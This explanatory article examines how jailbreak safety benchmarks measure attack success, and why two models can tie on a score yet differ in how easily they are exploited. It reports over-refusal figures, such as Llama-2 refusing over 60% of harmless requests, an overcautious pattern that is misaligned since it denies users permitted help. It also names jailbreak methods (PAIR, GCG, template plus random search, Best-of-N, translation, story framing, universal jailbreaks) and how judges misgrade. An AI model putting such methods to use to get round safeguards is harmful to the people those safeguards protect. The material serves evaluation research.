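# When two AI models tie on a safety benchmark but one is far easier to exploit

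## What do a safety score and exploitability each measure?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, for example to explain how to make a nerve agent or how to write a phishing email. Many also add filters that screen what users send and what the model returns. Refusal training, filters and any monitoring of the model's reasoning make up its safeguards. A safety benchmark tests these safeguards. Its designers write a list of requests, most of them harmful, send each one to the model, and report the pass rate, which is the share of requests on which the model behaved as they wanted, usually by refusing.

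A user who meets a refusal can ask again in another way. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold. Exploitability is how easily a given attacker can get that help, measured in attempts, time, computation or money. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, treat pass rate and exploitability as related but separate properties, so two systems can score about the same on plain harmful requests and still differ a good deal in how easily someone can bypass their safeguards.

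### One request, from prompt to percentage

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful requests, including one for a phishing email that would trick people into giving away their login details. A tester sends the request to the model, either as written or reworked by an attack. By default, the model generates a reply 150 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) at temperature zero, which means it always picks the most likely next token. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, then decides whether the reply counts as a successful attack. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three human experts and chose Meta's open model Llama-3-70B, which agreed with the humans about 91% of the time.

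The verdict is a 1 or a 0. The tester repeats all this for the other 99 requests and takes the mean. If J(q, r) is the judge's verdict on reply r to request q, with 1 for a successful attack, then the attack success rate (ASR) over n requests is

ASR = (1/n) × [J(q₁, r₁) + J(q₂, r₂) + … + J(qₙ, rₙ)].

If four of the 100 replies score a 1, the ASR is 4% and the pass rate is 96%. When the tester sends the requests as written, the two figures give the same information. Once an attack changes the requests, the ASR applies to that specific combination of model and attack.

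An attack success rate (ASR) is normally a fraction of goals, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The name is a little misleading because a goal may get many attempts. If a tester allows k attempts per goal and counts the goal once when any of them works, the result is ASR@k, so the single-attempt rate is ASR@1. Allowing more attempts can raise the figure but never lower it.

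A benchmark's designers choose everything that goes into that mean, including the requests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote the 510 harmful behaviours in *HarmBench* to match the usage policies of four AI companies, and removed or altered those that many people might want for good reasons. They chose carefully, but the behaviours are not a sample of what attackers type. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual test sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, most of them short, repetitive in structure and in English.

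Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even if the malware it writes would never run, because they want to measure the safeguards separately from the model's skill. StrongREJECT, another test set, also rates how specific and convincing the reply is, so a vague or useless answer scores low. The same reply can therefore count as a safety failure on one benchmark and as nearly harmless on another.

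Settings that seem minor can also affect the ASR. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with the phrase-matching judges common in earlier work, changing the number of tokens the model generates could change the ASR by up to 30%. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack against one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

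A model can also raise its pass rate on harmful requests by refusing more requests of every kind, and one that refused everything would score perfectly but be useless. Chao and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Llama-2, a Meta model that did well against several of their attacks, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna, which was much weaker on safety, refused 9%.

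### Stating who the attacker is

Security researchers have long insisted that a claim of robustness include a threat model, which describes the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that a threat model sets out the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and that without one a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For language models, a useful threat model also includes the attacker's budget and a definition of success.

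The attacker in the MLCommons benchmark can send one prompt and read one reply, but can't continue the conversation or see the model's system prompt or weights (the numbers that training sets). Even with these limits, Maple and colleagues found that the rate of unsafe replies across eight open-weight systems (models whose weights anyone can download) rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% on the same requests under attack. They call the difference, here 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap. For three of the larger systems the gap was negative, meaning that attacks produced fewer unsafe replies than plain requests did. Those systems may be robust, or they may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

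Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, assume a far stronger attacker, with ample computing power and, in some settings, complete knowledge of the model. Both groups report an "attack success rate", but the two rates measure different things, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful.

Attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed in advance, such as a known template or a file of prompts that worked on some earlier model. An adaptive attack changes in response to what the target does. The older literature on fooling image classifiers used "adaptive" a bit differently. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) separates the two senses, using "adapted" for an attack designed around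 a known defence and "self-adaptive" for one that tunes itself as it goes, though a determined person can do both.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models that were working as agents in 21 scenarios. The attacker could see each response and change its approach. The attack success rate was 0–1% when only the attacker's first move was scored, and between 8.3% and 19.0% after 15 rounds, with the same scenarios, defenders and scoring. A static test therefore gives at best a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could do. Chao and colleagues make the same point about their own tests of defences, which reused prompts found on undefended models.

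### The number obtained and the quantity it stands for

Suppose a clinical trial finds that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on standard care. These figures are certain for the people in the trial, but doctors want to draw conclusions about patients outside it. For that purpose, the 65% is an estimate, a number computed from the trial's patients. The survival rate in the wider population is the estimand, the quantity being estimated. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Comparison requires valid measurement* to argue that an attack success rate (ASR) is also an estimate, and that papers on jailbreaking seldom state what quantity it estimates.

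Their answer has four parts. There is a success criterion, s, which settles what kind of reply really is undesirable; the judge J is only a stand-in for it. There is a distribution of goals, 𝒟, meaning the range of harmful requests that the tester cares about and how much weight each gets; the benchmark's list is a stand-in for that. There are the conditions, 𝒞: the attacker's access, resources and information. And there is the aggregation, the rule that turns verdicts on single replies into a verdict on a goal. For the simplest aggregation, one attempt per goal, the estimand is

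α = the probability that s(r, q) = 1, for a goal q drawn from 𝒟 and the model's reply r under 𝒞.

Aggregation, or how a tester combines results across attacks, is the easiest part to overlook. Suppose there are two jailbreak templates and 100 goals, and one template works only on the first 50 goals and the other only on the last 50. A tester who reports the best single template gets an attack success rate of 50%, while one who lets the attacker pick a template for each goal gets 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that well-known papers use the label "Top-1" for both kinds of figure. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients* recommended the per-item method for images, taking the best attack on each one before averaging. The per-item figure can never be lower than the single-template figure, and it is closer to what an attacker with several tools can achieve.

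Two ASRs can be compared if they meet two conditions, according to Chouldechova and colleagues. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the estimands. If the 65% in the trial were survival after two years and the 40% survival after three, a larger sample would not make the figures comparable. A medical journal would not publish that comparison, but similar ones do get published in jailbreaking research. Their example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported an ASR of 89% for its own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival called GCG. For each request, the new method drew 392 replies and picked the most promising, while GCG drew only one. A fairer test would have allowed GCG 392 chances as well.

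The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each ASR must be a good measurement of its own estimand. The requests must represent the goals the tester cares about, and the judge must agree closely enough with the true criterion on both models' replies. Using the same procedure for both models does not guarantee this. For example, if one model's training data included the benchmark's prompts, its safety score would rise without its safeguards improving on other requests, and two equal scores would then mean different things.

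That paper is mostly concerned with differences that are not real, but the same reasoning applies to ties. If both conditions hold and two models truly have the same α, they are equal only for one success criterion, one distribution of goals, one set of conditions and one aggregation. Changing the conditions from "one plain request" to "a patient person with a folder of known jailbreaks" creates a new estimand, on which the two models may differ.

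### Why exploitability has no single value

In software security, too, exploitability depends on the attacker. Help Net Security's *Does CVSS 4.0 solve the exploitability problem?* describes it as the likelihood that someone will exploit a flaw, given the attacker's skills and capabilities, among other things. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) holds that a defence meant to stop rivals from copying a model by training on its outputs is likewise meaningful only relative to a concrete attacker. It describes that attacker by the number of queries allowed, the number of distinct prompts available and the kind of access.

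Exploitability is in this sense a relation between a model and an attacker, as "heavy to lift" is a relation between a box and a person. The results of Chao and colleagues make the point well, although the models are now old. They ran four attacks on four models with the same 100 goals and the same judge:

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular hand-written template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
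| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG (computed suffix) | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Template plus random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

Under the popular template, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tie at zero, probably because OpenAI had patched its models against that template, which was famous by then. PAIR works well against GPT-3.5 but fails against Llama-2. Llama-2 also did better than GPT-4 against PAIR but worse against random search, so which of those two is more exploitable depends on the attacker. GPT-3.5 did as badly as GPT-4 or worse in every row, which makes it the more exploitable of the two for these four attacks, though attackers outside the table could change that.

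### The standard suites of 2024

Since scores depend on so many choices, an obvious remedy is for all testers to make the same ones. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and a red-teaming suite is a fixed package of harmful goals, attacks, attempt limits and a judge that testers can run on many models. When Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench in February 2024, they counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks, with so little overlap that nobody could tell which attack was strongest. They ran 18 attack methods and 33 models through one pipeline. None of the attacks worked well on every model, but each model was vulnerable to at least one of them.

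JailbreakBench followed that spring. It fixed the goals and the judge but left the attacks open; its stated reason was that a good attack has to suit the defence it faces. It also published the successful prompts so that others could check them. In November 2024, *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, addressed a different problem, which was that each developer reported its own narrow choice of tests. As of March 2024, developers had tested leading models on only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. OpenAI's GPT-4o had no published result on any of the five benchmarks in *HELM Safety*. The Stanford team ran all five on 24 models.

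These suites made scores far easier to compare, but Maple and colleagues observe that developers can train against public prompts and optimise against a public judge, which raises scores without improving robustness. MLCommons keeps its own attacks secret partly for this reason. Maple and colleagues also observe that each suite sorts harms differently, so results for one kind of harm do not carry over between suites. A shared suite also doesn't solve the original problem, because it tests every model against the same attacker or set of attackers.

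In a hypothetical benchmark, models A and B each receive 500 harmful requests, sent once and as written. Both refuse 490, so both have a pass rate of 98% and an ASR@1 of 2%. The settings are identical and the judge makes no mistakes. The same attacker then spends a week with each model. With A, the attacker gets help with the ten requests it didn't refuse in the benchmark and, after hundreds of tries, with a dozen more. With B, the attacker needs only an afternoon to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable prompt that works on nearly all 500 requests. Both results are consistent with a score of 98%, so a buyer who has only the scores cannot tell which model is easier to exploit.

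## How sure can anyone be that two equal scores are equal?

Models A and B tied at 98% on one set of 500 requests. Another 500, written by the same people in the same way, would probably have given slightly different scores, and perhaps no tie. The strength of a tie as evidence of equal failure rates depends mainly on how many requests the testers sent, and most safety benchmarks are small enough that tied models could have meaningfully different failure rates.

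### Ten failures each out of 200

Suppose a benchmark has 200 harmful requests and two models, C and D, each fail on ten of them, which is 5%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a very large pool of similar questions. The standard error (SE) measures how far an estimate such as the 5% typically falls from the true rate over the whole pool. For a share p measured on n independent items, it is

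SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/200) ≈ 0.0154,

or about 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two estimates is noisier than either of them, because their squared standard errors add up:

SE of the difference = √(0.0154² + 0.0154²) ≈ 0.0218.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. The observed difference between C and D is zero, so the interval runs from −4.3 to +4.3 points. True rates of 3% for C and 7% for D are consistent with this result, even though D would then fail more than twice as often as C. Models with those true rates would tie or rank in the wrong order in about one test in 25.

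The 1.96 comes from an approximation that becomes less accurate as failures get rarer. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for rates near zero, gives 2.7% to 9.0% for each model on its own. Many published tests are also smaller than this one. Beyer and colleagues list papers that cut existing sets to 159, 100, 50 or 40 prompts.

### Perfect scores and rare failures

At a perfect score the formula for the standard error gives zero, as if 200 refusals in a row proved that a model never fails. There is a better way to read a clean result. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

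p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in 200 requests still allows a true rate of 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

Scores near the 100% ceiling therefore produce many ties that mean little. If one model fails on 0.1% of requests and another on 0.5%, both will score 200 out of 200 in about 30% of tests, despite the fivefold difference in their failure rates.

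Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides against different failure rates. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts in a row, so a benchmark of ordinary size can all but rule out a failure rate that high. Meeting the same standard for a 0.1% failure rate takes 2,995 prompts, and a model with that rate would pass all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73% of the time. Kaur therefore argues against dismissing benchmarks altogether, since they are informative about common failures, though close to useless for rare ones.

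Telling two models apart takes more prompts than putting a ceiling on one model's failure rate. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size when that difference exists. For two true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts needed per model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2% takes roughly 2,300 prompts for each model. This assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal (z = 1.96) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real (z = 0.84). JailbreakBench has 100 prompts and HarmBench has 510.

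Kaur calculates that distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one takes 4,670 prompts per model. In simulations of eight test suites, AdvBench, with 520 prompts, detected that difference only 22.6% of the time. HarmBench, which Kaur counts at 400 prompts, detected it 18.7% of the time, and no suite reached 80%. A developer could halve a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5% and, most of the time, these tests would show no significant change. Some researchers do report how small a difference their test could detect. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether safety in text carries over to the actions of AI agents, had about 252 observations per model and condition, and puts the smallest difference it could reliably detect at 10 to 13 points.

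### Equal within a stated margin

When a paper reports "no significant difference" between two models, it usually means that the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. A small enough test will nearly always produce that result, so the result can't show that the models are equal. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) separates detecting a difference from certifying that any difference is small. To certify this, a tester first declares a margin, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant. Two one-sided tests must then reject the possibilities that C is worse than D, or D worse than C, by at least the margin. In practice, the tester checks that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly inside the margin.

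For C and D, the 90% interval is about 3.6 points either way, so the tie shows equivalence within 4 points but not within 2. A 4-point margin isn't very useful when the rates are around 5%. A tester who doesn't want to defend a particular margin can report the smallest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a different setting. Here that would be about 3.6 points.

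Claims of equivalence rarely come with any of this. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as its original and found none with a numerical margin declared in advance. In about 70% of the 1,707 comparisons Singh gathered between compressed models and their originals, the test could neither show that the two were equivalent within 2 points nor detect a difference. These comparisons tested skills such as mathematics, but the same calculations apply to refusals.

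Scores can also be detectably different and still count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found statistically significant differences between the two languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and the declared margin for equivalence was 10.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compares small chat models with their quantized copies, which are smaller because they store each weight less precisely. In one test, on replies that already had a compliant opening, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B produced harmful content as often as the original. The automatic judge's verdicts gave a 90% interval for the difference of −3.0 to +3.0 points, inside the declared margin of 5. Kaya's own labels, on a smaller sample, gave −9.1 to +10.7, so the two versions counted as equivalent under the judge's labels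 but not under Kaya's.

### The same ten requests, or a different ten

So far the calculations have used only the totals. C and D answered the same 200 requests, though, so a tester can also compare them request by request. They might fail on the same ten, on ten entirely different ones, or on some mixture:

| | Same ten | Five shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Only C fails | 0 | 5 | 10 |
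| Only D fails | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Neither fails | 190 | 185 | 180 |
| Same verdict | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1.00 | 0.47 | −0.05 |

Requests on which the two models' verdicts differ are called discordant pairs. In a tie they split evenly, ten against ten or five against five, so you can't tell from the score how many there are. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version. If two models are each right on a share α of the items, the share that both get right can be anywhere from 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to α. At 60% accuracy, the range is 20% to 60%.

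The "same verdict" row looks reassuring even when C and D have no failure in common, because both models refuse nearly everything. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives the exact figure for this case: two observers who are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, still agree on 90.5% of items. Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

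With no shared failures, κ = (0.900 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05, close to the 0 expected from chance alone. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly corrects for chance agreement, because highly accurate language models would otherwise look alike.

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, meaning the prompts on which the two models got different verdicts, and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin flips would. Kaya sent 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit copy. The original complied with 45.0% and the copy with 34.8%. The verdicts differed on 67 prompts, with only the original complying on 54 and only the copy complying on 13. In 67 flips of a fair coin, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries.

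When two models tie, McNemar's test shows no significant difference, however many of their verdicts differ. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) describes a reward model (a model that scores other models' replies) whose accuracy changed by only 0.03 points after compression, although 60 of its 2,985 decisions went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the model had exactly the same score as the original, but in 128 of those the two models were right on different items.

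Discordant pairs also determine how large a test of equivalence has to be. If d is the share of requests with different verdicts and m is the margin, Singh's formula for 80% power is

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m]²,

assuming that the true difference is zero. For a margin of 2 points, models that disagree on 10% of requests need about 1,550 requests, while models that disagree on 2% need only about 310. Pairing therefore saves a lot of work when two models have similar weaknesses, and almost none when they share no failures. If C and D fail on exactly the same ten requests, d is zero and the formula asks for no requests at all, which is clearly wrong. The rule of three applies again: they could still disagree on up to 1.5% of requests like these.

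How much do the weaknesses of similar models overlap in practice? Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, built 150 models to find out. They took 25 mixtures of training data, three separate pretraining runs on each, and two rounds of the same safety training on each run, with the examples in a different order. Every model then gave 20 replies to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and the researchers correlated the models' non-refusal rates prompt by prompt:

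| What two models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates | Chance that a prompt which reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Training data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Reliably" here means in at least nine out of ten replies. A correlation of 0.8 is high, so most prompts that break one of these models also tend to break the others. But repeating the pretraining on the same data changed which prompts worked almost as much as switching data did. The data mixture had more effect on how often a model broke, accounting for about half of the variation in that rate. Two models can therefore have similar failure rates for a reason such as shared training data and still fail on partly different prompts.

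These models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots, and Chang and colleagues did not select pairs with equal scores. Their result makes it unsafe to assume that tied models share weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much two tied commercial models would differ.

### Requests that are not independent

Every formula above treats 200 requests as 200 independent pieces of evidence. Benchmark designers usually write requests in groups, such as 25 about malware and 25 about fraud, or several wordings of one request. A model that wrongly helps with one phishing email is more likely to help with the next, so the second request adds less information than the first.

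The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m now stands for the number of requests in a group and ρ for the correlation between verdicts within a group. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. If C and D's benchmark had eight such groups, its 200 requests would carry about as much information as 59 independent ones, and the interval for the difference would widen from 4.3 points either way to about 7.9. The 0.1 is illustrative, and Kaur notes that developers almost never publish the real figure.

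Miller measured the effect on real tests of ability, not safety. Accounting for the groups tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. When two models answer the same questions, the tester can apply it to the differences between their scores on each question, so any difficulty that both models have with a group cancels out.

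Testers can also resample whole groups of items instead of single items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) groups paraphrases of the same question this way, and cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

Repeated replies to one prompt also form a group. In its Claude 2 report, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn at least one reply worse than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. The rate per reply is more relevant to users, but nobody can calculate it from the published numbers.

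### Running the same test twice

Chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, the judge scoring the replies gave at least two different verdicts for 18% to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature zero, the verdict changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of requests, partly because the judge was inconsistent. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single reply matched the verdict from all the replies together 92.5% of the time.

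Even at temperature zero, a model can give different replies to the same prompt. Servers process requests in batches, and a different batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting tiny rounding difference can change one token, which then affects the rest of the reply. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that this changed the verdict in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, though the changes nearly cancelled out in the total.

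This is reassuring for overall scores but complicates request-by-request comparisons, because a model's verdicts will vary somewhat between runs. Kaya therefore used as a baseline an 8-bit copy that was nearly identical to the original in how well it predicted text. The copy's verdicts still differed from the original's on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, although its rate of harmful replies did not change significantly. Ten discordant pairs between C and D would mean little if two runs of C produced just as many.

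Attack results also vary between runs. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) begin *The Great Pretender* with a jailbreaking method that had a reported ASR of 80% against a recent closed model with filters. A prompt they generated with this method worked in only 5 of 10 attempts on the open model it was designed to break. Both figures can be true, because the 80% is a share of goals on one model and the 50% is a share of repeats of a single prompt on another.

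They ran four attacks on five open models and compared two rules for counting an attack as successful: one harmful verdict from the judge, or ten in a row. The stricter rule can only lower the attack success rate (ASR), and it did so by 12 to 24 points. The drop vanished when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so it came from randomness in the grading. Changing the attack's random seed moved the ASR by up to 20 points in most set-ups and by 50 in one.

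Those last figures are shaky. Monteuuis and colleagues mention an evaluation set of ten prompts, where one changed verdict moves the score by 10 points, yet they calculate their confidence intervals as if they had 1,000 prompts. JailbreakBench, the source of their prompts, has only 100. They also count five runs of each prompt as five independent trials. The experiments do show that a single run can be misleading, but the exact size of the swings is uncertain.

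Averaging several replies to each request reduces this noise. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, increasing the replies per question from one to ten cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. But more replies can't make up for too few questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to steady the score, because that changes the behaviour being measured. A request that a model would answer one time in ten at its normal temperature may count as a firm refusal at temperature zero, even though a user at the normal temperature could get the answer by asking again.

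## Can poor prompts or a faulty grader produce a tie?

Badly chosen requests or a faulty judge can make two very different models tie, because both cause systematic errors. A systematic error moves the score the same way every time, so collecting more data doesn't shrink it as it does the random sampling errors in the last section. If a judge keeps mistaking one model's harmless replies for successful attacks, sending 10,000 requests instead of 200 only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

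### From the true rate to the reported one

Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share a of requests. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it catches. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Out of 1,000 replies, 1,000 × a are real successes, and the judge counts a share TPR of them. The other 1,000 × (1 − a) are failures, and it counts a share FPR of those as well. Adding the two and dividing by 1,000 gives the attack success rate (ASR) that the tester should expect to report:

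expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which judge errors create a gap between two models with the same true success rate. Both models have a true rate of 50%, and the judge grades about 80% of each model's replies correctly, yet the expected scores are 46% and 60%. These scores would result if the judge caught 76% of successes and wrongly counted 16% of failures on the first model, against 90% and 30% on the second. Overall accuracy combines both kinds of mistake, so it can be the same for both models even when the mix differs.

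The same formula can hide a real difference. Take a hypothetical attack that works on 10% of requests to model E and 20% of requests to model F:

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 20% |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.0125 |
| Real successes counted | 9% | 17% |
| Failures wrongly counted | 9% | 1% |
| Expected ASR | 18% | 18% |

The attack works twice as often on F, but the models tie because half of the successes counted against E are the judge's mistakes. With 10,000 requests per model, the 95% interval for the difference would extend only 1.1 points either side of zero, and the models would probably pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, even though the true difference is 10 points.

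Two models can also look closer than they are when the judge has the same error rates on both. Subtracting one model's formula from the other's leaves

difference in expected ASR = (TPR − FPR) × difference in true rates,

so a judge with a TPR − FPR of 0.5 halves every gap. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared two judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 replies. A keyword judge, which looks for set phrases, and a GPT-4 judge both missed 13.2% of the real successes. But the keyword judge wrongly counted 53.2% of the failures, and GPT-4 only 4.8%. Given true rates of 10% and 20%, the keyword judge would report about 57% and 60%, and GPT-4 about 13% and 21%. On a benchmark of 200 requests, most people would read 57% and 60% as a tie.

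### Judges compared with people

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set, each with labels from three people. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier. The others were general-purpose chat models that Gao prompted to answer yes or no. Precision, in the table, is the share of replies flagged as successes that really were successes according to the human majority. The last column follows from Gao's other figures:

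| Judge | Precision | TPR | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same replies could have produced an attack success rate (ASR) from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The three chat models were small enough to run on a single free graphics card, and Gao did not tune their instructions or test any large commercial model, so these results are weak evidence of how the best available judges would perform.

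Gao also took replies that the judges had correctly flagged and added harmless text around them. Putting one sentence of refusal before the harmful content reversed 39% to 88% of the chat models' verdicts, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. Models differ in how they phrase their replies, so with a judge like these chat models, a model that apologises and then helps could score better than one that just helps.

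Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B the same 50 plain requests 100 times each, and counted a request as a success if any of its replies passed. Their keyword rule, which passes any reply without a listed refusal phrase, gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 80%, and a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's written criteria gave 50%. One of the researchers estimated about 42% from an informal reading. Some replies were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

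The main experiment includes a tie that probably comes from the grading. DeepInception, an attack that sets the request inside a science-fiction story, scored 0% on all three models under the preference-trained classifier. Under the Qwen3 judge, it scored 30% on Llama 2, 32% on Vicuna and 50% on Qwen3-8B. The classifier may have trouble recognising harmful instructions inside a story. However, nobody has compared the Qwen3 judge's grades with human grades on these replies either, and with only 50 requests, the 20-point difference between Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B is barely significant.

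No judge in that study was always the strictest. Attacks that translated the requests into less common languages had an average attack success rate of 96.0% under the keyword rule, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 replies selected for Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts such replies as successful attacks because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they give no help with the request.

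Allowing many attempts per request also makes it more likely that the judge will record a false success. If it wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in 50 failed attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of any attack before the researchers accounted for false successes and the lowest afterward.

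### One judge, different errors on different models

A false tie like the one between E and F requires the judge's error rates to differ between the two models, and there is good evidence that they often do. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, refused in a distinctive way that two judges often misclassified as compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same group's tests of a single attack, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave the opposite order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

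*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over several messages, compared the verdicts of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, with human labels. They agreed on 93% of replies from Llama 3.1-8B and 79% from Qwen3-8B. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83 for Llama 3.1-8B but only 0.12 for Qwen3-8B, which is little better than chance.

Beyer and colleagues ran the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on almost 5.3 million replies from 25 models. The gap between the attack success rates the two judges reported varied a lot across models, even among four derived from Mistral 7B. Beyer and colleagues had no human labels, so they couldn't tell which judge was wrong, but where the two disagree, at least one must be wrong by any single standard.

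They also found a case in which human grading nearly removes a gap between two well-known models. OpenAI had compared its o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. An automatic judge gave o1 a pass rate of 87.5% and Sonnet 78.9% (Beyer and colleagues read these numbers off a chart). If the models were equally safe, a difference that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. Human graders put the pass rates at 92% and 90%, a difference well within sampling error. The automatic judge passed fewer responses than the human graders did for both models, especially Sonnet.

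*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic results, based on 6,642 human labels of replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless replies, several automated judges did only slightly better than guessing. When the attacker sent plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

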